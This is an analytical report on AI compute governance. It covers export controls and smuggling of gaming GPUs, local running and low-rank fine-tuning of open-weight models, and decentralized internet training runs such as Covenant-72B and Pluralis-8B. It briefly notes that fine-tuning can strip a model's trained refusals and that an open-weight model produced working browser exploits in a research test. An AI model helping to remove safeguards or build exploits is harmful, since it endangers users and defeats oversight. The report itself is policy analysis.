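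The speed gap between gaming-card clusters and the best American hardware has probably widened faster than IAPS expected. The study's figure for 2035 was fivefold, but Blackwell Ultra is already about nine times as fast as an RTX 5090 by TPP. That comparison uses peak ratings rather than training speeds, and Blackwell Ultra is a much larger and more expensive product.

Access to the cards now resembles IAPS's improved-enforcement scenario. The United States stopped sales of the RTX 5090 D, and Nvidia shortened its list of authorised customers in Asia after sending inspectors and telephoning buyers to check that their businesses were genuine, according to a report described in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026). IAPS did not include a scenario in which China itself refused the cards.

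Smuggling of gaming cards also continues, as it does for complete data-centre servers. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Greg Lui with moving about $300 million of Nvidia hardware to China through Malaysia and Singapore, including RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s. That sum would buy about 150,000 RTX 5090s at the launch price. The real number of cards must be lower because the shipments included other products, but a single network may have handled a meaningful part of the stockpile that IAPS imagined. However, no publicly known cluster of gaming cards comes near that size. Telepolis attributes the demand to smaller AI laboratories, which fits the IAPS finding that Chinese users were running small or moderate workloads on such cards.

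### Tighter limits or an exemption

IAPS recommends that BIS deny the licence exception to sanctioned companies and their close associates, and for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. Exporters would have to investigate their customers to use the exception. IAPS also recommends that manufacturers make gaming cards more clearly different from data-centre chips. It would keep the "designed or marketed" test for now, because chip designers could work around every technical definition it knows of.

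Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an international agreement on AI could probably exempt gaming cards, provided that governments made reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and to prevent stockpiling. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would combine an AI chip with a small security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block uses that broke agreed rules.

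Aarne and Petrie think that intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would soon notice a state or large company using gaming cards on a large scale. Inspectors could also ask distributors for proof that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary consumers. The effort would become more obvious as one buyer took more of the world's supply, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that enough cards exist for it to succeed. The power calculation above supports their view that the effort would be detected, at least for a stockpile in one place.

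Aarne and Petrie's disagreement with IAPS over numbers is smaller than it appears. IAPS expects a stockpile to reach the level of GPT-4, while Aarne and Petrie are concerned with governing the most powerful models of the day, and both accept that gaming cards would not be enough to match those. An agreement that tried to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability could not rely on gaming cards falling short of the most powerful models. Aarne and Petrie reply that actors with more computing power will stay ahead and can use their better models for defence. That may hold for some dangers, such as software attacks, but it is less convincing where defence is slower or more expensive than attack.

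The case for exemption also fits today's export controls poorly. It assumes that states have agreed to inspections, but China has made no such agreement with the United States, and a cluster of gaming cards there would not need to be hidden from Chinese officials. American agencies might see the building, but they could not send an inspector into it or make its owner switch the cards off. Export controls therefore have to work before the sale, when the size of an order is one of the few warning signs available.

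The American retailer Micro Center has started to ask RTX 5090 buyers for photo identification, the place of installation and a promise not to export the card. Hardwareluxx notes that the law does not require this. Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* points out that the form does not record the card's serial number. Hardwareluxx says investigators could trace an exported card by that number, but only if the shop had recorded it elsewhere. The form may discourage casual resale, but Lautier doubts that it will affect networks that ship graphics cards by the container.

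Aarne and Petrie are sceptical of such restrictions even if small amounts of computing power prove dangerous. Governments could not realistically recall the cards already sold, so limits on new ones would do little to stop a malicious buyer while burdening everyone else. Acting before more cards are sold would not solve this problem, because enough are already in circulation for someone who needs only a few. Early limits would do more against a buyer who needs hundreds of thousands of new cards, but governments can watch for such buyers by monitoring bulk orders, without registering every gamer.

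Aarne and Petrie also expect malicious users with only a few cards to pose little threat, because secure hardware would keep the weights of powerful models from them. That protection does not cover models whose developers have already published the weights.

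## Running and adapting open-weight models on a few cards

Developers have published the weights of many capable models, some of which fit on a single gaming card. The card's owner can download one of these models, run it offline, and adapt it to a new task within hours. The machine's memory capacity limits the model's size, and its memory speed limits how fast the model runs.

### Small machines with large memories

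A gaming card has fast memory but only a little of it. Nvidia, Apple and others now sell small desktop computers with more memory, though it is slower. The main processor and the graphics processor share this memory, and a model can fill most of it.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | from $6,599 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, smaller version | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | from $4,999 |
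| Nvidia DGX Spark, larger version | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | about $5,500 to $9,000 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | $5,899 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $11,299 |

The card's price is from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, which notes that Newegg sold only one to each customer. German prices were falling by the end of November, to about €7,200, according to Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026). The DGX Spark figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, except the lowest price for 128 gigabytes, which is for Dell's version and comes from TechRadar's *Dell put Nvidia DGX Spark silicon into its Pro Precision workstation*. The Macs' bandwidth is from Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026), and their prices are from Engadget's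 *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*. Some machines are cheaper, such as one with an AMD processor and 128 gigabytes that HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* found for $3,650.

Demand from data centres partly explains these prices. The memory in such desktops comes from silicon wafers that manufacturers could otherwise use for high-bandwidth memory (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

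Export thresholds mostly don't cover this kind of machine. The RTX Spark, a related Nvidia chip for Windows computers, performs up to 1,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, according to *NVIDIA RTX Spark Mini PCs Now Available* (2026). Its TPP is therefore at most 4,000, below the threshold of 4,800. Its 128 gigabytes of memory can hold a model four times as large as the RTX 5090 can, even though the RTX 5090 is above the threshold. For running a model, memory matters more than the arithmetic speed that TPP measures.

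### How much memory a model needs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token so far, the machine keeps intermediate results so that it does not have to recompute them when it writes the next one. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. The memory a model needs is

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + cache + overhead

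The research group Epoch AI allows about 2 gigabytes for the overhead, the space that the supporting software takes up.

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a parameter can take only sixteen values. If the parameters in a small group range from −0.8 to 0.7, the software can space the sixteen values 0.1 apart, and a parameter of 0.537 becomes 0.5. The software also stores the spacing for each group and often keeps sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, so a "4-bit" model takes somewhat more than half a byte per parameter.

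Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's AI group Qwen released in August 2026, is a dense model, so it uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token. At 16 bits the parameters take 54 gigabytes, too much for an RTX 5090. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) ran a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B's predecessor, also 27 billion parameters, from a 16.8-gigabyte file, or 0.62 bytes per parameter.

The cache depends on the model's design. In Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers store results for every token. Each of them stores two sets of 4 × 256 numbers, at two bytes each:

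16 × 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes per token

A text of 65,536 tokens, roughly 50,000 words, therefore needs 4.3 gigabytes of cache. With the 16.8 gigabytes of parameters and the overhead, the total is about 23 gigabytes, which leaves room on the card. The longest text the model accepts without special settings, 262,144 tokens, would bring the total to 36 gigabytes, so the user would have to quantise the cache too.

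Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 2026 model from Nvidia, has a mixture-of-experts design. Part of such a model is made up of many separate blocks, or experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia launches 30B open-weight AI model for agentic tasks*, Nemotron uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. At 0.62 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 18.7 gigabytes, slightly more than the dense model.

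### How fast it can answer

To produce a token, the chip has to read every parameter that the token uses. The ceiling on speed is therefore

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

An RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 gigabytes per second from its memory. Qwen3.8-27B reads 16.8 gigabytes per token, so it can generate at most about 107 tokens per second on that card. Nemotron reads only about 1.9 gigabytes per token, so its limit is about nine times as high.

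| Machine | Qwen3.8-27B, dense | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 107 | 960 |
| DGX Spark | 16 | 150 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 37 | 330 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 71 | 640 |

Actual speeds are usually lower, because the chip must also read the cache and do the arithmetic. With 65,536 tokens in the cache, the dense model's ceiling on the RTX 5090 falls to about 85 tokens per second. Speculative decoding can increase speed. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together, so one reading of the parameters can yield more than one token. Nvidia supplies two draft models with Nemotron.

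Sixteen tokens per second is faster than most people read, but many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which Epoch AI notes can average 20,000 tokens. At the ceiling speeds, Qwen3.8-27B would take about three minutes to write that much on an RTX 5090 and more than twenty on a DGX Spark. HotHardware likewise found that dense models of this size are slow on such machines, while mixture-of-experts models are quick.

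### The cost of rounding

Rounding to 8 bits seems to reduce quality only slightly. Qwen describes the results of its 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B as "nearly identical" to the original's, though this is a developer's claim about its own product. Epoch AI warns that going well below 4 bits usually reduces quality significantly.

People still round large models heavily because the result can be better than a small model. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, using an index of test results from the firm Artificial Analysis. The score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, with no increase in memory. The 2026 model fits only when rounded to roughly 2 bits. If its score comes from the unrounded model, it overstates what the laptop can do.

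With more cards, the owner can keep more precision or run a larger model. Sixteen RTX 5090s together have 512 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 800 billion parameters at 4 bits before the cache and overhead. At the November price, they would cost about $106,000, excluding the computers that hold them. Two Mac Studios with 256 gigabytes each provide the same amount of memory for about $22,600, but with a twelfth of the combined bandwidth.

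However, size is becoming a less reliable guide to ability. Alibaba Cloud says that Qwen3.6-27B, from April 2026, beats the company's previous flagship on all major coding tests. Willison lists the new model as a 55.6-gigabyte download and the older one as 807 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, the older model would need about eight RTX 5090s, while the new one fits on a single card.

### Adapting a model with low-rank fine-tuning

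Conventional fine-tuning takes as much memory per parameter as the original training, about 16 bytes. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that is 432 gigabytes, which would take fourteen RTX 5090s to hold, not counting working data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small correction to them.

A layer of a neural network contains large tables of numbers, or matrices. Take a matrix *W* with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, the width of Qwen3.8-27B. It has about 26 million entries. Low-rank fine-tuning replaces *W* with

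*W* + *BA*

where *B* has 5,120 rows and only 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Their product has the same shape as *W*, but together they contain only 163,840 numbers to train, 0.6 per cent of the original. The number 16 is the rank of the correction, and the user can choose a larger or smaller one.

At that ratio, the whole model needs about 170 million trainable parameters, which take 2.7 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. If the user also quantises the unchanged parameters to 4 bits, a combination known as QLoRA, the total is about 20 gigabytes. That leaves 12 gigabytes of an RTX 5090's memory for working data, which limits the length of the training examples. Saving memory this way lowers quality, because a low-rank correction can represent fewer changes than full fine-tuning. It suits a new style or a narrow skill better than a large body of new knowledge.

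The computing time is modest. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of examples takes 6 × 27 billion × 10 million, or about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. An RTX 5090 running at 40 per cent of its rated training speed would finish in about five and a half hours. Adapting a model also requires little expertise. Nvidia described Unsloth Desktop, released in August 2026, as the first desktop application that both trains and runs models locally.

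How much fine-tuning can add is less certain. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) compared three families of fine-tuned models with their original models. Fine-tuning helped considerably with narrow tasks such as mathematics, but they report that it usually does little for general capability. They estimate that the gain becomes statistically significant, at about 2 per cent, when fine-tuning uses 14.4 per cent as much computation as the original training.

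The models they compared date from 2021 and 2022, before developers routinely trained models to reason step by step. Epoch AI's data include a more recent case, s1-32B, which university researchers made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on a small set of worked solutions. It scored about 60 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 47 per cent for the original. So a little fine-tuning can sometimes bring out abilities a model already has. It can also weaken a model's trained refusals to help with dangerous requests.

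### How far small models trail the best

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best open-weight models able to run on one top gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier.

The researchers first calculated the largest model that would fit at 4 bits, and set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Then they collected scores for the best open-weight models within the limit and for the best models of any kind, fitted a straight line to each group's progress over time, and averaged the distance between the lines.

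| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

The four results overlap because the Artificial Analysis index includes the first two tests. Small models are also more likely to have been tuned to well-known tests, so Epoch AI thinks the practical lag may be somewhat longer. The lag is longest when measured by users' votes, which are harder to prepare for. The scores came from public evaluations and developers' reports and were not corrected for the loss from 4-bit rounding.

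Another assumption now makes the estimate too cautious. Epoch AI set aside 6.6 gibibytes (7.1 gigabytes) for the cache of a text of about 8,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B needs less than 0.3 gigabytes for a text of that length at the same precision. Current designs therefore leave room for longer texts or slightly larger models.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, had newer measurements for open-weight models of any size, but none for consumer hardware. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average between January and May 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Models small enough for one card presumably trail by more.

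Qwen's published scores give a rough check. Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond in August 2026, while the best model in Epoch AI's 2025 data, Grok 4, had scored 87 in July 2025, so the lag on that test was no more than about thirteen months. Qwen also compared its model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from February 2026. It trailed slightly in command-line work, with 73.0 against 78.2 per cent, and by more on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, with 30.8 against 40.0. These results, from tests Qwen ran itself, suggest a lag of more than six months on some tasks, in line with the older estimate.

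Models of a fixed size are improving quickly. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model scored 13.3 per cent in its April version and 42.2 per cent in its August version. By November, a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab had reached 48.2 per cent. According to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される*, a 3-bit version of the Thinking Machines model runs in 13 to 15 gigabytes of memory, less than half the memory of an RTX 5090.

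Test scores can still overstate how useful these models are. Willison quotes Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally. In June 2026 Gerganov was using a local model almost every day, but for small routine tasks and "nothing really impressive".

### Whether the hardware is the channel

For the owner of a few cards, most of this capability comes from the computing power someone else used to train the model. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that recent language models had trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as a well-known 2022 formula recommends, which is roughly 400 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, training a model of 27 billion parameters requires about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take sixteen RTX 5090s more than forty years. Even 14.4 per cent of that computation, the share that Pistillo and Villalobos associate with a general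 improvement, would take them six years. Pooling machines over the internet, as the makers of Covenant-72B did, shortens the time only by adding many more chips.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in ways like this can save up to 90% of the training computation. Meta based Muse Glimmer, a model for a single graphics processor, on one of its larger closed models, according to Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*.

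Controlling small hardware would therefore be an inefficient way to limit this capability. Sixteen RTX 5090s have less total TPP than seven H100s. To cover as much computing power as one cluster of 20,000 H100s, a regulator would have to find about 3,000 owners of sixteen cards each, most of whom would be doing nothing dangerous. People who lost their cards could also still use the models. Starry Hope's *The DGX Spark and the Reality of Local AI Hardware in 2026* (2026) points out that online services offer the same open-weight models free of charge.

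Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder measure, a small tax on consumer chips that can run any software or have fast network connections. The tax would give manufacturers a reason to sell most chips in restricted form, like the processors in games consoles. The idea suited a market in which most buyers wanted to play games, but now that Nvidia and Apple advertise desktop machines for running AI models, the restriction would remove the feature that many customers are paying for.

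Controls on large facilities also leave a gap here. On the estimate above, training a 27-billion-parameter model takes about a sixth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A model that runs on one card can therefore match the leading models of a year earlier without triggering that presumption. Aarne and Petrie also note that breaking the protection of just one secure chip might be enough to extract a powerful model's weights. Any suitable machine could then run the copy.

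Private hardware frees its users from supervision. A company that offers a model online can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts, but nobody can do this when the model runs on a user's own disconnected computer. The same privacy is valuable to a hospital with patient records or a company with unpublished designs.

Having only a few cards also limits how many tasks a model can work on at once. After loading the 4-bit Qwen model, an RTX 5090 has about 13 gigabytes of memory left, enough for three simultaneous tasks with 65,536 tokens each. Sixteen cards could handle 48 tasks, while a cluster of 20,000 H100s running the same model could handle about 280,000. A small group therefore can't use its own cards to run a fraud or a research programme that depends on thousands of agents working at once.

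Some dangerous work needs only a few copies of a model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. This was a researchers' test, not evidence that criminals are doing the same on private machines. GLM 5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity ranking, so a model that fits on one card may not yet be able to do this. But small models improve quickly, and an individual can already afford the attacks. Browser makers could reduce this danger by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

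## Covenant-72B and other models trained across scattered machines

Several organisations have trained language models on machines in different places, connected only by the internet. Such training doesn't need a large building, so rules for large data centres could miss it. The finished models leave little doubt that the method works, but they are much weaker evidence that an actor outside the rules could gather enough chips to use it at the scale of a leading developer.

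### Why slow connections were an obstacle

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long the ordinary method, with a full exchange of corrections after every step, would take over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Its example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each correction takes 32 bits, and the factor of 2 covers sending one set and receiving another:

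2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

One step would take about eight days. DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. At eight days each, the run would take about 5,000 years, and the chips would be idle for nearly all of it. More machines would not help, because each would still have to send a full set of corrections. If each exchange must finish within ten minutes, such a connection can handle a model of at most about 600 million parameters.

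### Exchanging less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges:

1. Every node starts with the same parameters.
2. Each node trains alone on its own share of the data for many "inner steps".
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference combines all its corrections since the last exchange.
4. The nodes exchange and average these differences, update the shared model and start again.

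Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. This would cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

The loss arises because the copies drift apart while they train alone, and it grows with the number of copies. With eight nodes instead of one, a developer needs 1.5 times as much computation to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the requirement by another 1.5, a network of 10,000 nodes would need six times the computation of a central run. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and newer methods may do better. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) let each copy exchange only a small part of its parameters, which reduces communication enough for it to contact more of the other copies as the network grows. They report that this limits the loss.

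### Sending less each time

Developers can also shrink each exchange by rounding the corrections to fewer bits, as quantisation does with parameters, and sending only the largest ones. Covenant-72B, a model that volunteers and paid participants trained over the internet, used both techniques. Its software divided the parameters into blocks of up to 4,096 and sent the 64 largest corrections in each full block. Each correction took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a full block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, or about 146 times fewer. The nodes also exchanged corrections only once every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than in the ordinary method.

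Throwing away 63 of every 64 corrections would ruin the training, so each node uses error feedback, storing what it did not send and adding it to the next round's corrections. If a parameter needs the same small change every round, and that change is too small to be sent on its own, the unsent amount builds up. Covenant's software kept 95 per cent of the store from one round to the next, so this amount could grow to as much as twenty times a single round's change. By then it would often be among the largest in its block and would be sent. The nodes therefore make many small corrections late, and lose part of them to the 5 per cent decay.

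Epoch AI considers the combined loss from such methods modest in practice. The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo and 8-bit corrections to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as a small Qwen model from the same period that was trained with a similar amount of computation.

### Splitting the model's layers

With the methods above, each node must hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model of 72 billion parameters takes about 1,150 gigabytes, as much memory as 36 RTX 5090s have. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each node only a few layers. The first node computes its layers and passes the results to the second, and so on to the last, which measures the error. Corrections then travel back along the chain. Many pieces of text move through the chain at once, so nodes do not have to wait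 for one piece to finish.

The results passed between nodes are also large. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters, where processing one text of about 4,000 tokens produces 67 megabytes at each boundary between nodes. At 100 megabits per second, one transfer takes about five seconds, so a single pass through 32 layers on 32 nodes takes about three minutes. Training needs hundreds of thousands of passes.

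Pluralis Research, the company behind this system, changed the model to reduce the traffic. In its later 8.6-billion-parameter model, each token's results are a list of 5,120 numbers, and every layer adds its output to this list. Pluralis restricts all the layers so that their outputs can vary in only about 51 independent directions, so a node can send that many numbers and the next node can reconstruct the full list exactly. This cuts the transfer in the earlier example from five seconds to a twentieth of a second.

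Nothing is lost in transmission, but the model is more limited in what it can represent. Snewin reports performance similar to an ordinary model's at about 8 billion parameters. Nodes also spend proportionally less time waiting as the model grows, because doubling its width doubles the traffic between nodes but quadruples the computation in each layer.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

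Anyone could join without approval, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, so the nodes were data-centre servers, not home computers. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. The software used updates from at most 20 of them in each round, and 16.9 on average, so a typical round ran on at least 135 B200s.

In each round, Covenant-72B's servers computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing for 94.5 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1 was a seventh of the size, but its servers were computing for only about 82 per cent of the time because each exchange took more than eight minutes.

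Lidin and colleagues give the connection limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These limits are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds, because a compressed update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes and would take more than two minutes to upload. Downloading the other servers' updates would take additional time. The limits may apply to each chip instead of each server, in which case an ordinary home connection would be too slow.

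The published batch sizes imply about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days of training. *Orion-100B*, Cruz's report on a rival project, puts the rent of a server with eight B200s at about $50 an hour in mid-2026. At that price, renting the servers whose updates were used would have cost about $1.6 million.

Since strangers supplied the servers, the organisers had to detect useless or harmful updates. A program called the validator tested a sample of the updates by measuring whether each one reduced the model's errors. It also assigned each participant specific data to train on. An update that helped more with other data than with the assigned data received a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work. Participants earned rewards for updates that scored well through Bittensor, a blockchain network. On average, 24.4 participants were submitting updates at any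 time, so spare servers could replace those that left.

Open participation still made the run harder to plan. Fewer servers joined than the team had expected, so it had to extend the training schedule. Progress also stalled late in the run until the team reduced the size of each shared update.

Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two models of similar size that their developers had trained in ordinary clusters.

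| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where trained | Internet | Central cluster | Central cluster | Internet |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% |
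| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% | 63.3% |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two centrally trained models, although it was trained on less text. The comparison does not measure how much training over the internet reduced quality, because the three models used different data and training recipes. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and improvements in data since then could have hidden a loss in Covenant's quality. Results after fine-tuning were mixed. Covenant's chat version scored higher than K2's on a set of difficult mathematics problems (26.3 against 19.1 per cent) but lower on a collection of reasoning tasks (55.0 against 69.8).

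Neither of the two main models was close to the frontier by 2026. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

### Pluralis and the gaming cards

Gaming cards have been used mainly in much smaller training runs. In Pluralis's first public run, more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards around the world helped train a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Snewin counts 303 active participants, many with connections slower than 100 megabits per second. The network processed 36 billion tokens over three weeks.

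That is about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, one three-hundredth of the computation used to train Covenant-72B. Eleven RTX 5090s at 40 per cent of their rated training speed could do the same in three weeks. The 1,700 cards were not all running throughout, and many were probably older models, but the network also wasted much of their capacity. Nodes frequently dropped out during exchanges, and some averaged their corrections with only a tenth of the others.

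Pluralis improved the system and ran it again from May to June 2026. The resulting model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues 2026, *Agora*). The run used 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, nineteen times as much as the first. Per unit of rated chip speed, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a centralised cluster of H100s does with a model of similar size.

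More than half of the 330 contributed nodes were RTX 4090s and 5090s, and the others were workstation cards and L40S data-centre cards. Pluralis required at least 24 gigabytes of memory on the card, 80 gigabytes in the computer and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. It admitted only about 60 contributors at once, which was below demand, and two thirds of the 612 internet addresses that sent requests to join never got in.

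Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. It ran the first and last parts of the model on machines it rented, which provided 30 per cent of the network's rated speed, and it assigned four more machines to each of the five middle parts. Only its machines averaged the parameters, because contributors were too likely to disconnect. Pluralis-8B therefore depended more on central infrastructure than its list of contributors suggests.

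The model learned almost as well as a reference model that Pluralis trained on a central cluster. Avraham and colleagues gave the reference model the same compressed design, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but it does not measure how much the compression hurt learning.

About 23 H100s could have performed the same computation in the same 40 days. They would fill three servers.

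### Orion-100B and other large models

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to the size of its training run. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, and its developer, Macrocosmos, describes its training as the largest distributed run over the open internet. The company trained three copies of the model, each split across 16 nodes with one A100 chip per node, for a total of 48 chips in five American data centres. It stopped the run after about two days to save money, by which time the model had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total.

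The run used about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than either Pluralis run. Cruz presents Orion-100B as a test of the system, not a finished model. The test went well, with the chips training at about 65 per cent of the speed they would have reached side by side, not counting pauses to synchronise the copies. But at 9,000 tokens per second, Orion-100B would have needed nearly four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

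Cruz also argues that splitting the model makes it cheaper to take part. One A100 rents for about $1.25 an hour, compared with $50 for the server that Covenant-72B required. Owners of a single data-centre chip can therefore take part, and Macrocosmos plans to add gaming cards later.

0G Labs (2026) says that it and China Mobile trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over connections of one gigabit per second. In March 2026 the company began retraining the model in public and promised to release the weights when it finished. 0G describes the earlier project as a training framework, whereas Covenant-72B is a model that anyone can already download. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan by Bittensor participants to train a model with a trillion parameters. If every parameter were active for every token, training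 that model would take about fourteen times the computation of Covenant-72B for the same amount of text.

| Run | Hardware | Tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Pluralis, first run | Over 1,700 consumer-grade cards | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants with at least eight B200s each | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
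| Pluralis-8B | About 60 contributors at a time, plus Pluralis's machines | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Orion-100B | 48 A100s | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP |

### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for leading models such as Grok 4. Computation in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for leading developers. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close around the middle of 2031.

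Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to prevent this. INTELLECT-1 used 8-bit corrections and sent all of them. Using 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the corrections would reduce the traffic eightfold, enough for a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model, so such a run would take 64 times the computation. If the nodes also exchanged some parameters while they continued computing, the computation might increase another fourfold. Together these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. Developers have yet to show that all the techniques work together at that scale.

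The more serious limit is hardware. At the time, Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world, of which the largest data centre held less than 2 per cent. Many of the others are idle at times, but it is unclear how many of their owners would lend them. To estimate what a network could collect, Epoch AI looked at two earlier ones:

- **Folding@home**, whose volunteers lend their computers for simulations of proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 100 days would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4 and about 44 times as much as Covenant-72B.
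- **Bitcoin miners** own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre with a capacity of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Both ceilings are generous. The Folding@home figure assumes that volunteers would sustain their record computing power for 100 days, and that training would be as easy to divide as protein simulations, which need little communication between computers. The Bitcoin figure is an amount of money, because mining chips can't train models. To attract that money, a training network would need to offer investors returns like those from mining, and customers might not pay enough for a model weaker than those of the leading companies.

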